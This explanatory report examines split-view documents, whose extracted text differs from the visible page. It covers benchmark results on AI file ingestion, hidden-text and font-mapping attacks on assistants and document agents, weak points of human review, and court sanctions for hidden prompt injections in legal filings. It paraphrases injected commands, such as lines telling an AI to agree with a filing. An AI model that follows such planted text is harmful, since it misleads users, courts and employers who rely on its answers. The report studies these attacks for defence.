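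Kimi was exposed to all three semantic overrides but only seven of the eleven kinds of hidden text. Its software mostly dropped a hidden paragraph that stood alone, but let through three hidden characters attached to the visible code LARK-27. A dishonest supplier could change a notice period with a similarly short piece of hidden text.

A supplier who wants to mislead a particular customer can choose the gap and test it beforehand on the same public service. The supplier needs only one gap that works every time, and all seven services had at least one through the API, so a count of 12 does not mean roughly half the risk of a count of 21. The count matters more for accidents, where nobody chooses the gap. Even then, the benchmark weights all 25 gaps equally, although they do not occur equally often in real files.

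The harm is harder still to estimate. The test files are one page long, so their whole text could easily reach the model. Many companies instead cut long documents into pieces and give the model only those that seem relevant to a question. Liu and Ming point out that a planted passage may then never reach the model. Even if it does, it causes harm only if someone acts on the answer, and no one in these experiments did. There are certainly opportunities for harm. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) cites a survey in which 40 per cent of US workers who use chatbots at work had used them to summarise information from documents. No comparable survey exists of how many of those documents were split-view.

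### The same model by different routes

A company can change its ingestion stack without changing the model's name. Liu and Ming tested this by sending the same files to several versions of a model and through several hosts:

| Model | Route | Exposed gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | OpenAI's API | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's API | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft Azure | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's API | 18 |
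| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic's API | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic's API | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Amazon Bedrock | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's API | 15 |

Azure and Bedrock are cloud services that sell access to other companies' models. On Azure, GPT-5.4 no longer repeated text placed off the page, tiny text, text flattened to zero height, or the wrong order in one of the reading-order files. On OpenAI's own API, GPT-5.5 also no longer repeated the first three. Sonnet's total was the same on Bedrock.

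The Anthropic results are the strongest evidence that whether a service reads the hidden text depends mostly on the software that processes the file before the model. All three Anthropic models failed on exactly the same 15 gaps, even though Haiku is a small model and Opus a large one. If a more capable model were better at spotting false text, Opus should have repeated less of it than Haiku.

The improvement in GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret because a test that checks only answers can't distinguish a filter that removes tiny text from a model that receives the text but ignores it. Liu and Ming attribute the change to the ingestion service, and they are probably right, since Azure dropped the same three gaps while running the older model. Neither change had much effect on the semantic overrides.

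Web chat was safer than the API for some companies and less safe for others. Anthropic's figure rose from 15 on the API to 19 on web chat. The Qwen results are not fully comparable, because the API test used Qwen-Long and the web test used Qwen 3.5. A difference as small as Grok's, 17 against 18, also means little because researchers ran the web tests by hand.

Gemini's web chat failed on none of the 25 files, most likely because Google's software gave the model pictures of the pages. This protection did not hold when the researchers submitted much longer documents. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) had reported the same effect in a very small test in *Too Easily Fooled?*. They hid white text in PDFs of simple sums and tested six models from 2024 and 2025. When they gave the models screenshots of two of the files instead, none could read the white text.

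Running a model on one's own computer does not avoid the problem. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for this, let through the false content of 16 and 17 gaps, respectively. Liu and Ming counted false content that reached the text given to the model, even if the model did not repeat it. This test is stricter than the one they used for the commercial services' APIs, which counted only false content that the model repeated, so their comparison between the two groups is only rough. Neither program was vulnerable to the two gaps that use /ActualText, because their extractors ignore it.

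A customer's contract for "GPT-5.4" does not specify an extractor. The test files can help identify it because each extractor makes different errors. In the laboratory, a four-page PDF distinguished all 16 tools. The method is less exact on a live service, since the company may clean up the text after extraction, but it can still show which version of a page the model is getting. The service's own account of its extractor may not be reliable. Kimi's web chat once displayed a trace of the extraction library it was using, then gave an answer that didn't fit that library.

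### Newer tests and other file types

All seven companies have released newer models since March 2026, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 25-gap test on them by November. The closest work is Li's study of Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, which came out that month.

Li examined ten extractors and found 31 places in an Office file where their output differs from what a person sees. In 19 of these places, the output includes content the person can't see, and in the other 12 it omits content the person can see. This is the closest equivalent for Office files to Liu and Ming's PDF catalogue, although Li counts locations in the file rather than causes.

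Display settings in spreadsheets can create a kind of split that PDFs don't have. In Li's example, a budget total is stored as 1,000,000, but a common setting makes Excel show figures in thousands, so the manager sees $1,000. An extractor that ignores display settings passes on 1,000,000. The file contains no hidden or false text, since both numbers come from the same cell.

Li turned such differences into five attacks, none of which used an instruction, and tried them on eight products. Four were chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four were coding agents, programs that carry out multi-step computer tasks for a user. Each product was misled by at least one attack. The attack based on display settings misled all four assistants and three of the four agents in at least nine out of ten attempts. An attack counted as successful only if the answer adopted the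 planted reading without noting a discrepancy.

Gemini did worst, with all five attacks succeeding, although the same chat product had failed on none of Liu and Ming's short PDFs. A good result on one file type therefore doesn't show that a product will do well on another. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents' stored memories, offers a possible reason. It reports how three chat services presented the same eight uploaded files to their models, based on two sessions with each service. Gemini converted Excel files into plain rows of values. Claude put the text of PDFs and Word files directly into the conversation but needed a separate tool to open a spreadsheet. If a product draws pages only for some formats, drawing them can't protect against attacks in the others.

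The most relevant test for web pages is a little older and covers the opposite case, in which people see the dangerous text but the AI cannot read it. In *Poisoned Typeface*, Paz describes a page built by the security company LayerX. The stored text was mostly video game fan fiction, but a special font made the browser show instructions for giving an attacker control of the reader's computer. In December 2025, the researchers asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, whether the page was safe, and all of them missed the instructions. In Liu and Ming's terms, this is a failure of completeness, because the dangerous part of the page never reached the assistants in readable form.

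### Assistants that notice and answer anyway

The tests so far treat an attack as a success or a failure. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment from November with a result somewhere in between.

Howard made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, each with five questions and an optional challenge. The second version also contained a hidden sixth question, an ordinary quadratic equation. He gave both versions to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved the hidden question correctly and noted that it was not on the printed page. Neither added anything when given the first version.

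The hidden text also asked the assistants to name their maker and version, requested a cryptographic signature, and included a phrase from *The Shining*. The answer sheets contained none of these. Codex acknowledged the extra question and immediately stated that it was treating embedded notes addressed to AI as document content rather than instructions, but it still solved the question.

This fits the distinction between hidden instructions and hidden claims. The assistants ignored text that sounded like a command from a stranger, but a sixth algebra question looks like part of a quiz. The warning would help a teacher only if they read the answer sheet closely instead of just copying the answers.

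By Li's rule, both runs would count as failed attacks because the assistants reported the discrepancy. A teacher who received six answers to a five-question quiz might not agree. Howard acknowledges that the evidence is very limited. He ran each assistant once on each version, which produced four answer sheets in all, and he did not control how either product processed the PDF, so the results cannot establish a failure rate.

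### Agents that act on documents

An assistant that writes a wrong summary leaves the decision to a person, but a document-processing agent may enter a figure in a database or approve a claim by itself. *MALDOC*, by Shekhar, Bordoloi and colleagues, describes a system built to test such agents. The system uses a language model to find the fields in a PDF that a decision depends on, then alters what software reads there through hidden text, changed fonts or overlays.

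The study used 200 documents with 1,000 questions and built six agents, for fields such as finance and healthcare, on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Grok. The headline success rate for the attacks is 86 per cent, but the definition of success is very broad. An attack succeeds if it makes the agent give a worse answer, use a tool differently, or merely consume more computing resources than it did on the clean document.

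This definition could count an agent as compromised for doing what its designers wanted. The agents had instructions to call in a human if a document contained contradictory information. An agent that spotted the contradiction and did so would be using a different tool from the one it used on the clean document, which the definition treats as a sign of compromise.

The abstract states that the attacks caused "72% task degradation", but in the body of the paper this is a share of the successful attacks. With an overall success rate of 86 per cent, that implies that about 62 per cent of all attacks made the agent's work worse. Even this figure is doubtful, because the reported results are inconsistent. The 86 per cent is supposed to include every attack that caused extra resource use, yet extra resource use occurred in an average of about 88 per cent of runs across the models and methods tested.

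Some of the planted text also consisted of instructions, such as ones meant to complicate the agent's planning, so the results don't separate obeying commands from believing false facts. Shekhar and colleagues provide reasonable evidence that a changed field can affect an agent's later actions, which tests of summaries can't show. But because their agents worked in a simulation and GPT-4o dates from 2024, the percentages are a poor estimate of what a bank's or hospital's system would do today.

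### How companies have responded

Liu and Ming told all seven companies about their findings before submitting the paper, and they say the discussions are continuing. They warn against treating a company's reply as confirmation that its service is affected. They do not link their reports to the three gaps that disappeared in GPT-5.5.

LayerX reported its web page to AI companies on 16 December 2025, and according to Paz most of them rejected the report as outside the scope of their security programmes. Anthropic closed it the same day, citing rules that exclude social engineering (tricking a person into doing something harmful). Google first gave it high priority and later closed it. Microsoft accepted it the next day, asked for the full 90 days before publication, and was the only company to fix the problem completely. LayerX sells security products and has an interest in making AI companies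 look careless, but the dates and the quotation from Anthropic's rules are specific enough to check.

The social engineering argument has some force in that case, since the user has to read dangerous instructions on the page and follow them. It would be much weaker for the contract, where the manager reads nothing false in the document and gets the wrong notice period from the assistant.

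## Why does human review fail to catch it?

Human-in-the-loop review assumes that the person and the machine are judging the same content. Schlegel describes the version that courts depend on, which is trust that the record a judge reads is also the record the software processes. In a split-view document the assumption is false, and how much a person can still catch depends on what the organisation asks them to look at. The customer in the contract example could arrange its review in any of these ways:

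| Arrangement | What the person reads | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| A person clears the file, then the machine acts on it | The page | The page |
| The machine summarises the file, then a person approves the summary | The summary | Whether the summary seems right |
| A person compares the summary with the page | Both | The claims the person compares |

### Clearing the file

Suppose a manager reviews a supplier's contract before it enters the company's contract system. She reads every clause, decides that 90 days' notice is acceptable, and releases the file. The system then extracts 30 days and puts the wrong date in the calendar. She read the visible text correctly, and a slower reading or a second manager would also have found 90 days. The same problem can occur when a clerk checks an invoice before a payment program reads the amount from it.

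A reviewer's approval covers only the version she sees, but colleagues may well take it as approval of the whole file. That could increase the risk if the company's software applies fewer checks to documents an employee has cleared than to documents from outside.

### Approving the summary

If the assistant summarises the contract first, the manager reads that the customer must give 30 days' notice. She can judge whether this is clear and whether it matches anything she already knows. If she negotiated the contract, she may remember that the notice period was 90 days. Otherwise she has little reason to object, since 30 days is an ordinary notice period.

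This check works against errors that look wrong, such as the strange end date that the altered mapping table produced, but someone who plants a false claim can choose a plausible one.

### Comparing the summary with the page

A manager who puts the summary next to the contract has a real chance of finding the 30, because the page contradicts it. Other differences are harder to find:

| Difference | Example | What it takes to notice |
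|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claim | The summary says 30 days, the page 90 | Finding the notice clause |
| Added claim | The summary mentions a discount that the page does not | Making sure the discount appears nowhere in the contract |
| Omission | The summary leaves out the notice clause | Reading the whole contract with the summary in mind |
| Tilted rating | The summary calls the terms low-risk | Forming an independent opinion of the terms |

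The reviewer might naturally check the figure by searching the PDF for "30 days", but the search function uses the extracted text. In a viewer that follows the altered mapping table, the search succeeds and highlights the place where the page shows "90 days". She will miss the difference if she notes the match without reading the highlighted words.

If a summary omits a clause, a reviewer can check every sentence of it against the page, find them all correct, and still not know that the clause is missing. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, suggests that clinicians find omissions in draft notes particularly hard to spot because they have to recognise what is absent.

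Experienced readers notice some omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patient records, and the physicians reported missing information more often than invented information. We can't tell from the comments how much the physicians overlooked. Doctors also know roughly what a patient's record should contain, just as a contract manager expects a notice clause and may ask why it is missing. The manager would be less likely to notice that an unusual clause was missing, such as a price rise in the third year.

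A skewed rating is the hardest case to catch because an editor can't disprove it from the visible text or look up the correct rating. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, hid instructions in scientific papers and had GPT-5-mini review them. General instructions had only minor effects, but instructions aimed at specific parts of the review changed the ratings and the weaknesses it listed. One generous score also looks normal because honest human judgements vary a great deal. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, which found that a second committee would have rejected about 57 per cent of the papers the first accepted.

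### An invented example with 1,000 files

The numbers in this example are invented. A company processes 1,000 files, of which 10 are split-view documents. Its staff sign off every result, but they compare only 20 per cent of the results with the page, chosen at random. When they compare a split-view file, they notice the difference 90 per cent of the time. The number they can expect to catch is:

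10 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 1.8

The other 8.2 go through, and all 1,000 files carry a sign-off. Anyone who relies on the sign-offs later cannot tell which 200 files a person compared. The review reduces the share of files that will mislead the system from 1 per cent to 0.82 per cent.

A dishonest supplier who sends this company a single split-view contract has an 82 per cent chance of getting it through review. The staff also have a 14 per cent chance of catching none of the ten, in which case the company might conclude that it has no problem.

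Asking staff to concentrate harder would barely change the result, since they don't look at most of the pages at all:

| Results compared with the page | Differences noticed | Expected catch out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 100% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 90% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 90% | 9.0 |

Real staff would choose files by judgment rather than at random. They would probably compare the most valuable contracts more often, which would help catch false claims in those contracts. But they would also pick out results that look odd, which would not help them find a false claim chosen to look normal.

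### How often people check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. In an open question, they asked whether people check the results they get from AI. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75 per cent reported checking at least sometimes, and 13 per cent said they always do. People may overstate how careful they are, and the question concerned AI use in general, so the survey doesn't show how many would open a contract to check a summary of it.

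Respondents' methods for checking AI answers would often miss a hidden claim. A quarter said they compare the answer with other sources, commonly through a search engine, which wouldn't help verify the terms of a private contract. Another 11 per cent check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that these people may not check when errors are hard to spot. One respondent who doesn't check explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

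### How many errors they find

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. In a survey, 90 per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

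This is a small study with only four errors, and editing a draft reply is closer to approving a summary than to comparing one with its source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested the comparison itself in a larger experiment. In it, 162 people each judged 15 AI answers about three articles on endangered animals. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had made the wrong ones plausible. One group could open the original PDF, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

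| What people could consult | Average time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full PDF | 46 seconds | 74% | 91% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 84% |
| An AI explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 98% |

The two right-hand columns are estimates, calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates on the assumption that exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. People who saw the AI explanation caught far fewer errors than the others but were just as confident in their judgements. The comparison is a little unfair to AI explanations because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead.

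Retrieved paragraphs did well here because they came from the real article, but they would make things worse in the contract example. A tool that retrieves supporting passages normally searches the extracted text, so it would show the manager a 30-day clause that matches the summary. An AI explanation based on that text would also support the summary. Only the people with the PDF consulted a source that would still show 90 days.

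Irons and colleagues excluded a participant's results for an article if the participant had not opened the PDF or had looked at too little of the other material, and they replaced participants who did this repeatedly. The 74 per cent therefore measures how well people do when they actually check, and it suggests that the 90 per cent in the invented example is optimistic. However, the participants were members of the public with no stake in the answers, so a contract manager might do better.

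Checking every document also takes a lot of time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each. The reviewer caught 32 per cent of the planted errors with one lookup in the companies' filings, 48 per cent with three lookups and all of them with nine. The test involved no people, but a company could apply the same arithmetic to its staff. If a lookup takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes and saves time overall only when more than 4.5 per cent of briefs contain an error.

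With those figures, a company where 1 per cent of files are split-view would spend more time comparing every file than it would save by catching the split-view ones. But the comparison would also catch ordinary AI errors, and the loss from a missed notice deadline can far exceed ten hours of work.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes 1999 aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who found that people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed such lapses in 2010 to the way people divide their attention. The bias persists with newer AI tools, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)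 notes that its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that found people rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. The company could ask the manager to enter the notice period from the page before the assistant's answer appears. The manager would then see the 90 and the 30 side by side. This check would cover only the facts the company thought to ask about.

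Automation bias can't explain every failure, because a manager who doesn't trust AI at all could still approve the contract before the system misreads it.

### Agreement and disagreement

A second opinion is valuable because two people reading the same page are unlikely to make the same mistake. If they read different texts, their agreement may mean very little. The manager might accept a 90-day notice period because the company can easily plan that far ahead, while the assistant accepts a 30-day period because it is short. The record would show that both approved the notice terms. If the contract has 40 clauses and only one figure differs between the versions, they would also agree on the other 39 clauses.

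Disagreement between the AI's answer and what a person reads in the file is better evidence, but people can already explain it as an ordinary AI mistake. Suppose the AI in the invented example also makes ordinary mistakes, and staff notice them in 5 per cent of the normal files they compare. The 200 compared files would then produce about ten ordinary errors and 1.8 from split-view documents, so an employee who always blames the AI would be right in about 85 per cent of cases. When she changes the notice period from 30 to 90 and moves on, she fixes only that one answer. The file stays in the system, and the next colleague who asks gets 30 again.

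An error caused by hidden text can look identical to an ordinary AI mistake. In one summary from the chart-review study, the AI described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate". A hidden claim in a split-view medical record could produce the same one-word change. Nobody appears to have tested how often reviewers who see such an error suspect the file. Liu and Ming recruited no human subjects, and the experiments on human checking used ordinary documents.

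### What people and models do notice

Human review can work well when the reviewer has independent knowledge. *For the record* reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Clinicians who check the notes of their own consultations were in the room, so they can compare the notes with what they remember.

Reviewers can also catch errors by checking the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, according to an AI summary, a doctor had increased the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. A clinician checked the full record and found that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done.

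People have found hidden text, including in a Connecticut court case. White text takes up as much room as black text, so it may leave an odd gap between paragraphs or at the end of a line. Selecting everything on the page can also reveal it. These checks are much less useful against very small text, and a semantic override leaves no gap.

Some assistants report a mismatch without being asked, as both did in Howard's quiz experiment and three did in Search Engine World's test. Such a warning gives the reviewer a reason to suspect the file, which an ordinary wrong answer does not. But a model can give one only if it has some sign of the mismatch, such as a picture of the page as well as the text. Liu and Ming do not report how often the models they tested produced such warnings.

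### Rules that require human oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise automated decisions. He argued that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security. Governments adopt flawed systems because a person is nominally in charge, and the agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the harm. An experiment he published with Chen in 2019 is consistent with this argument. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, participants who saw a risk score with a pretrial case file were no more accurate in their decisions than those who did not see a score.

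Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. A company could gather such evidence by adding harmless split-view test files to its normal workload and counting how many its staff catch.

His argument mostly concerns people who defer to an algorithm or can't judge its advice. The manager who clears the contract has neither problem. She reads it correctly but never sees the text the system will use, so better training would not help her.

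Johann Laux replies to this kind of pessimism in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that overseers are unreliable but argues that institutions can plan for their failures, much as democracies plan for the failures of officials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also treats oversight as a matter of organisational design. One of its tests requires responsibility to lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who approves summaries without knowing what text they came from would struggle to meet that standard. The results for speech-recognition notes challenge Green more directly, since they suggest that people can oversee well when they know the material and can see what they are checking.

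Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
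- stop the system.

High-risk uses include sorting job applications, assessing people's creditworthiness and helping judges interpret facts and law. The customer's contract assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

An overseer could have all of these abilities and still never see the machine version of a document. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to show it to the overseer, although a regulator could reasonably argue that effective oversight of a system that reads documents is impossible otherwise. For some biometric identification systems, the article requires two people to verify a match separately. A second person would not help with a split-view document unless one of the two looked at the extracted text. Article 15 may be more useful, since it requires protection against inputs designed to make a model err.

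Most of these duties under the Act were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

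## What happened when litigants and job applicants tried it?

Since May 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States have punished people for hiding instructions to AI systems in their filings. Researchers who examined almost 200,000 résumés found hidden text in about 1 in 100, mostly lists of skills rather than instructions.

### Parauapebas

A farm tractor driver sued his employer for R$842,500 in overtime and other payments in the labour court of Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará. His two lawyers added a line to the initial petition in white capitals on the white page. It told any artificial intelligence to contest the petition superficially and not challenge the documents, whatever other command it received.

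The court used Galileu, a generative AI system that helps labour judges and their staff analyse filings and draft decisions. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* reports that a regional labour court in another state developed the system and that the council overseeing Brazil's labour courts adopted it nationally. According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, the judge wrote in his decision that Galileu had raised an alert and blocked the suspect content. The court then changed the colour of the text to reveal it.

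In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of another state's bar association, credits people rather than Galileu, writing that the court noticed irregularities while examining the petition. The press reports cite the decision on this point, so Galileu probably did raise the alert. None of the reports explains what Galileu looked for, so it is unclear whether it would catch text hidden in other ways, let alone an altered mapping table. Sagin also writes that, judging by public documentation, Brazilian court systems generally have no filter for hidden text and rely on people to review the AI's output.

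On 12 May 2026 the judge fined the lawyers 10 per cent of the value of the claim, about R$84,250, which they must pay jointly to the federal government. The law allowed up to 20 per cent. He found no actual harm because the employer had never filed a defence, so the command could not have led an AI to write a weak one. But he held that filing a document containing the command is wrongful in itself, whether or not the command works.

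The judge fined both lawyers but not the client, who had no part in writing the petition. Brazilian law ordinarily leaves it to the bar to discipline lawyers. The judge reasoned that he could fine them himself because that rule protects a lawyer's independence in representing a client, which doesn't extend to sabotaging the court's systems. He also reported both lawyers to the bar, which suspended them within the week, for 30 days.

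In a joint statement quoted in O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, the lawyers denied acting in bad faith. They said they had aimed the command at the defence filing, which lawyers write, and not at the judge, and were trying to protect their client from AI. The command's wording supports their account of the target, because defendants contest petitions. The explanation is still odd, since it means they tried to spoil the other side's work rather than the court's. One of them said separately that she practised in other areas of law and had not seen the case file before the ruling. The lawyers announced an appeal, but no appeal decision appears to have been published.

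### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued New York Bariatric Group in the Connecticut Superior Court in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. In a later filing, he used tiny white type to tell any AI model reviewing the document to produce output that agreed with it. Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* dates this filing to 26 July 2026. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, quotes a further passage in which he asked for a clerk's earlier ruling against him to be reversed. A second filing that day contained a shorter version of the hidden text, according to Security Affairs' *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions*.

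The hidden text took up space on the page, which led to its discovery. The court's order to Elliott mentions extra white space in the two filings that his other pleadings did not have. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, an article for the news site 404 Media, credits someone working for the court with noticing it. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, write that Judge Walter Spader Jr. spotted it himself while reading on paper. Bush and Gray are probably right, because the order attributes the discovery to "the Court", which in American legal writing usually means the judge, and Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, cites the decision as saying that he read a printed copy of the motion before denying it. The judge described the type only as "tiny-point", while Koebler, who downloaded the filings, gives its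 size as 3 points.

The court ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealing text, but he hid text again in a document he filed on the morning of the hearing. The hidden text included a greeting, with the hope that nobody could see it, and a link to a YouTube video.

Spader ruled on 6 August, in what Bush and Gray believe is the first decision to impose sanctions for a prompt injection aimed at a US court. Connecticut's court rule on AI was written to address invented case citations. It requires people to verify what an AI tool produces for them, but doesn't cover tampering with what goes into another person's tool. Spader therefore relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its proceedings. He found no American precedent, so he cited the Parauapebas decision, which he had translated with Google's Gemini.

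*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes much of the reasoning. Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side addresses the judge without the other side's knowledge. Courts forbid this because the opponent gets no chance to answer, and Elliott's opponent could not have answered an argument it couldn't see. Elliott could have addressed the court's possible use of AI in visible text. Spader treated Elliott's decision to hide the text as evidence of a malicious purpose.

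The comparison is imperfect because the judge in an ordinary ex parte communication knows what the party said, whereas Elliott's text would have bypassed the judge as well. The text was also in a public court file, where Koebler's outlet later found it. But Spader's broader argument, that a filing can only be trusted if what the reader sees is what the filer wrote, doesn't depend on the comparison. It would apply equally to a hidden claim, such as a false date in the machine version of a contract attached as evidence. Unlike with a command to an AI model, which nobody writes by accident, intent would be hard to prove in such a case because scanning software can produce a wrong date.

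Spader also had to decide whether a failed attempt deserved a sanction. His court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling. "The wrong lies in the attempt," he wrote, and he described its target as any AI tool a reader might use. This is close to the Brazilian judge's reasoning, and there is a practical argument for it. If courts punished only successful attempts, they would have to prove that an AI system had acted on the text and that its output had influenced someone. They would rarely have the evidence, particularly if the other side's lawyers owned the tool.

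Those lawyers are also at risk. Spader warned that an opponent's documents, a witness statement or an expert report could corrupt the output of an AI tool that reads them. In 2025, security researchers disclosed that instructions planted in an uploaded document could manipulate Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers.

As a sanction, Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must now bring paper documents to the clerk's office. Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct. It fits the problem because hidden text doesn't show on a printed page. If the clerk scans the pages, the new file's text will come from what was printed on them. Elliott can continue his lawsuit, and he can still use AI to prepare his filings if he checks the results.

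### Was it an audit?

Elliott told the court that he had been auditing it. Some of his requests had come back with only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading them. He said he had meant to put the instructions in one filing and had copied part of them into the other by mistake. When Spader asked why he had continued after the warning, Elliott said the later messages were a joke.

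The worry behind this is reasonable, because a litigant who receives a one-word order can't easily tell whether a judge, a clerk or software considered the request. Spader suggested asking the court openly, which would produce a statement of its policy but would not test whether everyone follows it.

In an email to Koebler, Elliott argued that only two outcomes were possible. Either the court used no AI and nobody would ever discover the text, or an AI system would come across it and so confirm that the court was using one. But the court used no AI and still found the text. Elliott also left out the most important outcome, in which an AI system obeys the instruction and nobody notices.

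A bigger problem is that the test could not have answered his question:

| Ruling on the motion | If only people read it | If an AI system also read it |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | The argument persuaded the judge | The system followed the hidden text, or the argument persuaded the judge |
| Denied | The argument failed | The system ignored the hidden text, or the judge overruled it |

Either ruling could have followed whether a person or software read the motion. A useful test would have asked for something harmless and recognisable, like the absurd words that teachers hide in assignments. If such a word had appeared in an order, Elliott would have had good evidence that software had drafted it. Instead, he asked for agreement with his own motion, which would have told him little about whether the court used software and could have won him a favourable ruling. Spader did not find the explanation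 credible.

### More cases in Brazil

A similar case arose in Salvador, Brazil, where a worker's appeal dated 6 May 2026, six days before the Parauapebas ruling, ended with a line of white text below the closing formula. The line called for every request in the appeal to be granted. According to the decision, which the legal news site Migalhas published, the judge asked her court's IT department to investigate. The department and staff from the regional court that developed Galileu both confirmed that the appeal contained a hidden command.

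In June, a judge in Sousa, in the state of Paraíba, fined a lawyer R$32,800 for inserting hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reported on 30 June that a higher court had denied the lawyer's urgent request to suspend the penalties. This was not a final ruling on the fine.

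The same month, the bar association of Rondônia suspended a lawyer under investigation for the same technique. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that the association's president acted before the court's formal notice arrived, citing the gravity of the case and the public reaction to it.

The practice has since reached Brazil's highest court. Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, reported on 1 October that Justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined a lawyer R$5,000 for using prompt injection. The lawyer was defending a man accused over the 8 January 2023 attacks on government buildings in Brasília.

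Brazilian courts have begun to treat hidden commands as a separate category of misconduct. A technical note from CIJMG (2026), an advisory body of the courts in Minas Gerais, distinguishes them from AI-invented citations. It treats filing an invented citation as negligence, but hiding a prompt as "inherently" deliberate and a form of procedural fraud. Assuming intent works for text explicitly addressed to a machine, but it would be a poor rule for split-view documents in general because many are accidents.

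### How many résumés contain hidden text?

Courts learn of hidden text when somebody happens to notice it, so their cases don't show how common it is. For résumés, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a systematic count. It examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the research. One set contains 83,277 résumés from July 2024 to November 2025, and the other contains 113,405 from employers' application databases, going back to July 2019.

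The main detector first applies simple rules to find text that a person could hardly see, such as type smaller than 4 points or letters almost the same colour as the background. These rules pick out about 2 per cent of résumés. A language model then reads only the suspicious passages and classifies each as apparent manipulation or an apparent accident. The detector flagged 1.19 per cent of the recent set and 0.91 per cent of the older one, 2,030 résumés in all.

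To check the results, the researchers built another detector, which gives a model pictures of the pages along with the extracted text and asks it for differences. Both detectors processed 62,029 résumés from the recent set, and people then reviewed a sample:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Reviewed by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
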